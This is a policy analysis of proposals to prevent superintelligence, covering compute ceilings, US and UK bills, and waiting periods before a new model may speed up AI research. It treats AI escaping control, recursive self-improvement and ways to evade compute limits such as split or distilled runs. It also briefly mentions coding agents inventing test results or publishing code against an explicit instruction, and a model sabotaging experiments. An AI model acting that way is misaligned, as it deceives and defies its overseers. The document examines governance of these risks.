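Inspectors can check a model's training compute without understanding the model. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. Anyone who knows how many chips the centre has and how long they ran can tell whether it could have reached that total. Chips are also easier to trace than ideas, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, and 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling.

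### What the proposals would prohibit

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 as a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It sets four conditions:

- AI systems may not improve other AI systems.
- No system may be able to break out of its environment.
- Nobody may build an unbounded system.
- No system's general intelligence may reach a superhuman level.

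Only the last condition leads to a numerical limit, because the plan uses training compute as a proxy for general intelligence and would require licences for large training runs. The ban on AI improving AI supports that limit, since automated research could otherwise find ways to build more capable systems with the permitted compute.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes ceilings of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it, along with stricter legal liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The second ceiling is loose enough that it would hardly affect a single agent, though it would limit a very large population of them. A model that uses 500 billion weights for each token needs about 10^12 operations per token, so the ceiling would let it produce 100 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies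 working at 100 tokens a second each.

MIRI's draft international agreement, from November 2025, is far stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Both MIRI's ceiling and Aguirre's are meant to prevent AI that people can't control, but MIRI's is a thousandth of Aguirre's, so there is no consensus on how much compute is dangerous.

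Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It combines a compute threshold with a ban on superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one. After that, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need permission to develop such systems and approval to deploy them.

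The threshold, which Landes calls a hard computational ceiling in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, would be one only during the pause. The permanent ban applies to superintelligence and sets no numerical threshold. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

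People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

ControlAI also drafted a British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has no compute ceiling. The government would monitor who supplies and uses computing power, but the offences concern what a system can do and how people develop it. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Developing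 one, intentionally or recklessly, could bring a life sentence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. The draft defines this broadly enough to include AI that designs or manufactures specialised chips, so it covers all three feedback loops that Forethought described. AI could still do such work if a person specified or approved the objectives and methods before each important stage. This exception lets researchers keep using a useful tool, but the approvals could become a formality, as they did in advanced chess.

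| Text | Limit on compute | Limit on ability | AI that does AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences for large training runs | No superhuman general intelligence, escape or unbounded systems | Banned |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 for training, 10^20 a second for running | Stricter liability for autonomous, general and intelligent systems | Slowed indirectly by both ceilings |
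| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 for training, 10^23 for further training | No superintelligence | Banned, along with similar research by people |
| US bill | 10^25 triggers a pause, then a need for approval | No superintelligence | Restricted as a dangerous ability |
| UK draft | Monitoring only | No system that can overpower the state | A crime unless a person approves each important stage |

### How a fixed ceiling weakens

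A compute ceiling limits capability only while training methods stay the same. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, matching a model that takes C operations to train today will take C/g^t operations in t years. The table shows this number for a model that now takes 10^25 operations.

| Years from now | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows sixfold yearly |
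|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

Developers could also keep using the full 10^25 operations and get a better model. If training efficiency grew sixfold a year for three years, the best model under that ceiling would match one trained with 2.2 × 10^27 operations using today's methods. That is more than double what Aguirre would allow now.

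Estimates of the growth rate differ. Anson Ho and colleagues, in a 2024 study with the research group Epoch AI, found that the compute needed for a given level of language-modelling performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months means yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Epoch's later work, which combined results from many benchmarks, gave higher figures than the 2024 study. Threefold is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, and sixfold is high but possible.

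Two well-known models provide a rough check. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model 21 months later. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula above gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It did better than the original GPT-4 on most public tests with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that training efficiency rose at least 2.8-fold a year. But V3 learned partly from the output of another DeepSeek model, and its total excludes the compute used for that model.

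Algorithmic progress might slow under a ceiling on training compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If they are right, developers limited to small models would benefit less from past discoveries. They would also find it harder to make new ones, because they could not test ideas at the scale where they help most. The tables of growth rates come from years when nobody faced a ceiling, so they may overstate how fast a ceiling would weaken.

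Developers can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute when people run it. The model may write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep one that passes a test. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods of improving finished models, including better prompts, tools and further training. Most of the methods improved performance on the relevant tests as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. They usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained just below MIRI's ceiling could perform some tasks as well as one trained with 5 × 10^24 operations.

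If the law counts each training run separately, a developer could get around a ceiling by training a model to just under the limit and then starting another run from the same weights. Counting all the operations used to produce the weights would prevent this. It would not prevent distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one, because the new model's own count can be low even if the existing model is far above the limit. MIRI's separate limit on further training and Aguirre's limit on running speed address parts of this problem. The US threshold counts only training, although the pause would also stop developers from fine-tuning any model above the threshold.

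### What each ceiling would rule out

Comparing the thresholds with known models gives an idea of how much usefulness would be lost. Some of the figures come from Epoch's estimates and others from the formula, and most are rough.

| Model | Training compute | Above MIRI's 10^24? | Above the US bill's 10^25? | Above Aguirre's 10^27? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | No | No | No |
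| Each main model in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering study | 2 × 10^22 | No, but monitored | No | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | No, but monitored | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |

By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The leading developers don't publish figures for their 2026 models, but they almost certainly exceed that threshold too. The US pause would therefore affect every company at the frontier, but not specialised programs like AlphaFold.

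The table overstates the loss in one respect. GPT-4 finished training in 2022, and if efficiency has tripled each year since, matching it four years later takes about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. Even MIRI's ceiling would then allow new models somewhat better than GPT-4. The draft agreement would also let people keep the models they already use. The larger loss would be future improvements and abilities that only the strongest models have, such as the skill at finding software flaws that made Mythos 5.1 valuable to defenders.

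A pause could also make existing systems worse. Under the US bill, a company could keep offering a released model but could not fine-tune it. If users found a request that made the model give dangerous advice, the company could not retrain the model to fix this. It might have to block such requests with a separate classifier or withdraw the model. The department could order changes to a dangerous system, but it would not yet have its staff early in the pause. An exemption for safety repairs would help, although a developer could describe many improvements as repairs.

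The Trump administration's objection is mainly economic. Common Dreams quotes President Trump telling the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" and would encourage superintelligence. According to The Standard, critics of stricter controls also warn that slowing American developers would make the country less competitive. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti replies in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that a ban on superintelligence would let other AI development continue, including for defence and science. This is a fair answer for AlphaFold, but less convincing for general models, because nobody knows how much further they can improve before they become superintelligent.

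### Definitions that catch too much

Better algorithms weaken a compute ceiling but not a ban on superintelligence. Under such a ban, a system that can disempower humanity is illegal whether it took 10^27 operations to train or 10^22. But developers can't calculate in advance whether a system will have that capability, and testing it may be dangerous. The ban therefore has to specify how close to that capability developers may come.

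The American sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described their ban in two ways. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company that sells a chatbot able to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions as well as most people would have reason to worry that the ban covered it. In the press release, this part of the definition covers only systems that exceed people across most domains, and The Standard describes the bill's definition in much the same way. This version is much narrower, but it doesn't specify whether "people" means the average adult, whom frontier models already beat at many mental tasks, or the best expert in each field.

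The UK draft defines superintelligence by the harm it could do rather than by comparison with people, so a superhuman chess program would not qualify. It is harder to define what the draft calls precursor skills, abilities whose growth suggests that superintelligence is near. These are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. The government would have to require developers to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering training data and not rewarding them during training.

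Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and finds that it also becomes much better at breaking into computers. The draft presumes that any activity which materially improves a precursor skill carries a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. To convict the company of recklessness, prosecutors would still have to show that it went ahead without properly considering the risk, or when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Failure to follow the required precautions would normally be enough to show this. Good intentions would not be a defence to a charge of intentional development. Because a life sentence is possible and nobody has yet established which work would be illegal, a cautious company might avoid much ordinary work on programming.

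ControlAI's draft contains some protection against this. The government would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions went no further than the risk required, and review that explanation at least every six months. It would also have to create a scheme for reporting accidental results without fear of prosecution. These provisions would make the law less arbitrary, but they leave the most difficult technical question to the regulations. The filtering experiments suggest that skill at finding bugs is much harder to remove than facts about viruses.

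### Enforcing a ceiling that has to move

Hiding a large training run is difficult, but a run could be split across several sites. With 16 H100s at the speed assumed above, a developer would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A hundred such groups, all small enough to avoid MIRI's requirement for monitored facilities, could reach it in 18 days if the connections between them caused no delay. Real connections would cause a lot of delay, but researchers are working on ways to train models across distant sites. MIRI's draft would ban that research and relies on tracking chips from the factory so that few people could collect hundreds of them unnoticed.

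Under the UK draft, work done wholly abroad would not be an offence, so a foreign company could train a superintelligence in its own country. The draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, but Sobel concedes in PoliticsHome that his bill may not produce an international agreement on its own. The US bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using measures such as export controls.

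One answer that supporters of compute ceilings give to improving algorithms is to keep lowering the ceiling, which the annual adjustment in the US bill would allow. While efficiency triples each year, the department would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year to hold permitted ability constant. After five years, the threshold would fall from 10^25 operations to 4.1 × 10^22. If a chip costs two dollars an hour to rent, the cost of a training run at the threshold would fall from about $14 million to about $57,000. Inspectors who began by watching a few dozen companies would have to watch universities, small firms and some wealthy hobbyists.

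Lowering the threshold also requires someone to measure how fast efficiency is improving. If the department assumed a threefold annual gain when the true figure was sixfold, the permitted ability, measured in today's training compute, would double each year. A government that favoured the industry could also use the same power to raise the threshold.

The other answer is to slow the efficiency gains by restricting research. If restrictions reduced the annual gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, then after three years matching today's 10^25 model would still take 4.6 × 10^24 operations instead of 3.7 × 10^23. Regulators would have far more time before they had to police small projects. But efficiency research is hard to police because it needs only a few people and a modest number of chips, and its results fit in a short document. A ban would also stop work that makes AI cheaper for everyone,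 including work that lets a hospital run a useful model on its own computers. The UK draft restricts only research that AI carries out with little human direction. This would block less useful work, and such research may produce most of the future gains, but human researchers would remain free to make efficiency gains that weaken any ceiling another country adopted.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals has become law. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's ceilings remain policy proposals, and no government has adopted MIRI's draft agreement. In the United States, Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. The bills went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the legislation, but the Los Angeles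 Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Both bills were still in committee after the November elections, in which, according to Landes, the Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, then called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from the first day. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills, because unfinished legislation expires when the new Congress begins in January 2027. To become law, the bills would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

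Sobel's bill is less likely to pass because it is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were still considering narrower measures on national security.

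Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, when MPs would normally debate its principles. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described an upcoming debate as the first of its kind, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill. Burnham has warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he wants international agreement that people must be able to control AI, developers must disclose risks, independent experts must check their work, and AI must serve the public good. His proposals include no ceiling on compute or ability.

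## A waiting period before a new model may help to build the next

A government could restrict how soon a company may use a new model to build a better one, without capping compute or capability. The effect would depend on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and most of the evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

### How much faster AI makes AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems, and that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. He does not infer an eightfold gain, because code is only part of research, but he assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. An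 agent that writes 200 lines for a job that used to take 50 would quadruple the amount of code without advancing the research any further.

Asking researchers how much faster they work is not much better. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had problems with its sample size, questions and framing.

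METR then did its own study, relying mainly on results. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw test results for unreleased models and data on training and compute, and interviewed employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the best score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

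METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It gave this estimate a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the real improvement may be smaller than it shows, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. These models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. One could argue that from the released models alone, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

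The cause of the acceleration is less clear. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but said this number was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company as a whole would work only about 1.8 times as fast.

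Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR was unsure how to interpret some of what it saw. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

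Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7-fold in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its own figure was higher than the Haiku estimate because it included newer models.

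METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's present rate of progress with its earlier rate, whatever the cause, while the August statement compared research with AI to research without it. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the present rate would be about 1.2 without that contribution, so AI's growing help since October 2025 has made progress about 1.6 times as fast. AI's total effect must be somewhat larger, because researchers were already using it before then. Anthropic could therefore have been right that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though the overall rate of progress had nearly doubled. METR still judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. It is too early to say whether the faster pace will last, since much of the evidence for it comes from models only a few months old.

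METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. It also found that people, helped by AI, still do most of the research, and that AI rarely makes important contributions on its own. The loop is therefore already speeding up, but people can still interrupt it.

### What the wait covers

In September, Amodei (2026) called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "progress will still seem fast." His next essay, on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic immediately adopted a short version of it.

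Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes both Anthropic's own waiting period and the one Amodei suggests for the law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He suggests that the legal waiting period last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and that a qualified agency be able to lengthen it substantially. During that period, the law would prohibit using any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models.

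Amodei prefers a waiting period to a ban on "AI that improves AI" because the phrase covers a wide range of activities. Companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. Full recursive self-improvement is at the other extreme, and he considers it dangerous for any company to attempt. A ban would have to sort the activities between these extremes into permitted and forbidden ones, while a waiting period would allow most of them after a delay. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control.

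Someone still has to decide which models must wait. If "the frontier" means the best model in the world, a company slightly behind the leader would never have to wait, however fast it was improving, whereas if it means the company's own best model, every developer that makes progress is covered. The word "significantly" causes a similar problem. If the law ignored gains of less than 10 per cent over the previous model, a developer could almost double a model's capability through eight successive gains of 9 per cent without ever having to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had waited.

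Anthropic's rule exempts work on safety, alignment and security. This helps safety researchers, who can use the best available model two weeks before their colleagues who work on capabilities. But much research advances both safety and capabilities. When Zhang and colleagues tried to stop a coding agent from inventing test results, success would have made the agent both more honest and better at programming. A company could therefore describe much of its ordinary research as safety work if it wanted to.

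Anthropic's customers face a different restriction. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5, they are switched to a weaker model when they work on frontier language models. This safeguard depends on the customer's task rather than the model's age, so after the 14-day waiting period Anthropic's researchers can use a new model for work that a competing laboratory can't do with the public version.

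### How much longer a generation takes

A simple model shows when a wait has most effect. Assume that building each generation of models takes 180 days of unaided research, that AI makes the research s times as fast, and that all work stops during a wait of w days. The time between generations is then

T = 180/s + w

| Speed-up from AI | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
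| None | 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
| Twofold | 90 | 104 | 150 | 180 |
| Tenfold | 18 | 32 | 78 | 108 |
| Hundredfold | 1.8 | 16 | 62 | 92 |

If AI doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes a generation about 16 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait cancels the speed-up entirely. If AI makes research a hundred times faster, the 14-day wait makes a generation almost nine times as long. The 14-day wait therefore has little effect today but would slow research greatly if it became very fast, which is when people would have most trouble following it.

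The difference is even greater if each generation speeds up the next. Suppose the speed-up starts at twofold and doubles every time. Without a wait, ten generations take 180 days altogether, and the tenth takes about four hours. A 14-day wait after each generation raises the total to 320 days, a 60-day wait to 780, and a 90-day wait to 1,080. The combined waits set a minimum duration for a process that would otherwise have run away within six months.

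Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks this gain is pitifully small. He assumes that AI would escape Anthropic's control after six more generations, in which case the 14-day waits would delay the disaster by 84 days. This matches the model, in which the total delay is the number of generations multiplied by the wait, however fast the research goes. The legal version would delay the disaster by 360 to 540 days. He considers six generations an optimistic guess, so either delay could be shorter.

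A rule that imposes one wait per generation also gives developers a reason to make fewer, larger improvements. A company that reached the same level in five generations instead of ten would save 70 days under Anthropic's rule and 300 to 450 under the proposed law. Each new model would then differ more from the last one studied. The company would save less time in practice, because it would do more of the work with older, weaker models.

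The assumption that AI speeds up everything equally is also doubtful. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and better research assistants don't automatically shorten that. If 90 of the 180 days are a training run of fixed length, a generation takes 135 days when the other work goes twice as fast and 91 days when it goes a hundred times as fast. Anthropic's wait would make these generations about 10 and 15 per cent longer. The wait would then be a modest delay at any speed, because the fixed training time would already prevent the loop from running away.

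### When older models keep working

Work does not really stop during the wait, because the rule covers only the new model. Researchers can continue with the one before it. If the older model speeds up research by a factor of a and the new one by a factor of b, the wait delays the next generation by

w(1 − a/b)

as long as the older model does not finish the job first. The table shows the time to the next generation when a is 2 and b is 4.

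| Wait | If all work stops | If the older model continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 45 days |
| 14 days | 59 days | 52 days |
| 60 days | 105 days | 75 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 90 days |

In 14 days the older model does work that would take 28 days unaided, so the wait adds only a week. With the 90-day wait, the older model builds the next generation without any help from the new one.

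At higher speeds, the wait no longer guarantees even 14 days between generations. An older model with a fiftyfold speed-up could do 700 days' worth of unaided research in 14 days, enough for nearly four generations. Several new models might exist before anyone was allowed to use the first of them for research.

But none of these models could speed up the work until its own wait had ended. In the growth equation from the discussion of prediction, the rate of improvement would depend on capability as it was w days earlier:

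dI/dt = I(t − w)^p

Capability can then still grow quickly, but it can't become infinite in finite time, even if p is above 1, because the models already cleared for research determine how fast it grows for the next w days. The wait limits acceleration, so "speed limit" is a misleading name. A company that already has a very fast model may keep using it at full speed.

Anthropic's staff polls give a rough idea of how much a waiting period would delay research. The twelvefold productivity that employees reported was about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If the true gains had the same ratio, a wait would delay research by half its length. That delay would be one week under Anthropic's rule and 30 to 45 days under the proposed law. If the newest model were hardly better than the last, the wait would delay research very little, but it would also do almost nothing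 to slow the loop.

The proposed law's 90-day wait would have affected Anthropic much more in 2026 than the company's own 14-day rule. The first of the three unreleased models finished training in July. If it was a large enough advance to count, the law would have kept it out of capability research until October, when the third was finished or nearly so. Researchers would have had to develop the later two mostly with models from before July. Under the 14-day rule, they could have used the July model by mid-August at the latest.

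### What people can learn while they wait

Slower research makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that learns about a technology both from watching people use it and from the passage of time, whereas economists usually assume that regulators learn only from use. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast a technology may grow and changes as the regulator learns, gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later.

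The result supports Amodei's suggestion that an agency should be able to adjust the wait. But the result is about a cap on the rate of growth, and a wait does not cap that rate while older models continue to work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when anyone in a country may develop AI above a specified level of capability, which is closer to the theory. Under Amodei's similar fifth principle, the government would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security. Such thresholds would limit progress directly, but they require an agreed measure of capability, and none exists.

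Fourteen days is enough to repeat a standard set of safety tests or let a small team look for obvious faults, but probably not enough to understand a model. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with unusually good access and was still unsure how to interpret the evidence, although it was studying a whole company rather than a single model. Many other precautions take even longer. One use for the extra time, according to an introduction to a two-part analysis of pacing by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, is to improve security around biological laboratories. No laboratory will replace its locks and screening procedures in two weeks, so only the delay accumulated over many generations of models would help with this.

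A more basic weakness is that Anthropic's wait ends on a fixed date, whatever testers have found. If they discovered on the twelfth day that a model sometimes sabotages experiments, the rule would still allow researchers to start using it two days later. Anthropic would presumably extend the wait, but the rule wouldn't require it to. The agency in Amodei's proposal could make the extension compulsory. A stronger rule would end the wait only when the model passed specific tests, though this would also give the developer a reason to train models to pass those tests.

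A similar idea predates Anthropic's rule. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed that companies write speed limits on AI development into their responsible scaling policies, the rules they set themselves for handling more dangerous models. Forethought reasoned that the most extreme risks might appear only after AI had begun to accelerate its own progress. Anthropic's policy already has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has crossed it. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands under the policy. If Cotra is right, a 14-day experiment seems a weak response to a danger the company had identified in advance.

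### Checking the 14 days

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it observes the wait. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint and adds that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Its writer compares the rule to the written instructions he gives his coding agents. One agent twice published code after he had forbidden it to do so in capital letters. He has found that software that blocks an action works better than an instruction not to take it.

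Anthropic could enforce its rule in the same way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If it kept each new model on such a cluster for 14 days and gave accounts only to safety and security staff, capability researchers could not use the model by accident or under deadline pressure. The system would also record who used the model and for what, and an outsider could inspect that record.

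The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit are the obvious outsiders to use, and the essay suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as capability research. This would answer much of the criticism, provided that the evaluators see enough. thezvi thinks that laboratories have not fully given evaluators the employee-level access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Records of capability research would be among the most valuable of these secrets.

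### Stricter limits on self-improvement

Many critics want the government to forbid self-improving AI, not just delay it. Representative Ro Khanna responded to Amodei's earlier essay in September by calling for a ban on AI that can "improve itself and exceed human capability" to the point that people lose control, along with criminal and civil liability, according to the Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). In the same exchange he also wrote of a pause, a weaker demand. Representative Casar, whose bill to ban superintelligence also targets recursive self-improvement, responded to the November essay with "Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

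A ban would remove the weakness that Häggström describes, because it would not expire after each generation. But it would have to define what it covers. If it covered only AI that builds a successor without people, it would prohibit something no company can yet do and would not affect today's acceleration. METR found that AI mostly contributes as an assistant, so a ban strict enough to stop that acceleration would have to cover programmers who ask Claude to fix their code. Such a ban would sacrifice a lot of usefulness. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's progress would slow by more than a third if it gave up only the help that AI has added since October 2025.

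Under a middle course, the leading laboratory would never use its best model for frontier research. It could sell the model to customers and use it for safety work, while its capability researchers used the next best. In the example with speed-ups of 2 and 4, this lengthens the time between generations from 45 to 90 days, as a 90-day wait would. At higher speeds, this rule slows research more than a fixed wait does, because it applies for as long as the model is the best.

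This rule would be easier to check than a ban, since inspectors would only have to look for one model in one group of research projects. But a model would stop being restricted as soon as the company trained a better one. The company could make a small improvement, call the result its new best model, and let its researchers use the previous one. The rule would also stop applying to a company that lost the lead, so two companies of nearly equal ability might each prefer to be just behind.

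### Whom a legal wait would favour

Some critics object to the proposed law for the opposite reason, that it would restrain Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that regulating frontier laboratories lets established companies write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

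The charge about incumbents is partly right. The testing, evaluators and record-keeping that come with a legal wait would cost each company roughly the same amount, and a company that has just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market can afford them more easily than a newcomer. But the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A small firm that builds video tools would not have to wait, and a firm still catching up could use its best model freely until it came close to the leaders.

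Within the leading group, a wait should do the most harm to the company that gains most from its newest model, which may well be the leader. By the formula above, a company whose new model is four times as useful for research as its last one loses three quarters of the waiting period, while a rival whose new model is only a quarter more useful loses a fifth. This makes the law look less favorable to Anthropic, at least while Anthropic is ahead, though a company that had fallen behind would have good reason to support it.

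Companies that the law covers could, however, lose ground to those it does not. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese ones are generally six to 12 months behind. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed an American company by 30 to 45 days per generation, as the staff polls would suggest, the total delay over six generations would be 180 to 270 days, enough to use up a six-month lead over a competitor that did not wait.

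## Restraint when rivals do not stop

A country that makes its own companies wait while foreign ones continue takes the same risk as a company that stops work alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work in 2026, although no law required it and their competitors kept going.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This has some logic, because a company that stops while a less careful rival continues may fall behind without making anyone safer. But a company with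 a large lead also has the least to lose by pausing. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, faults the new policy for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

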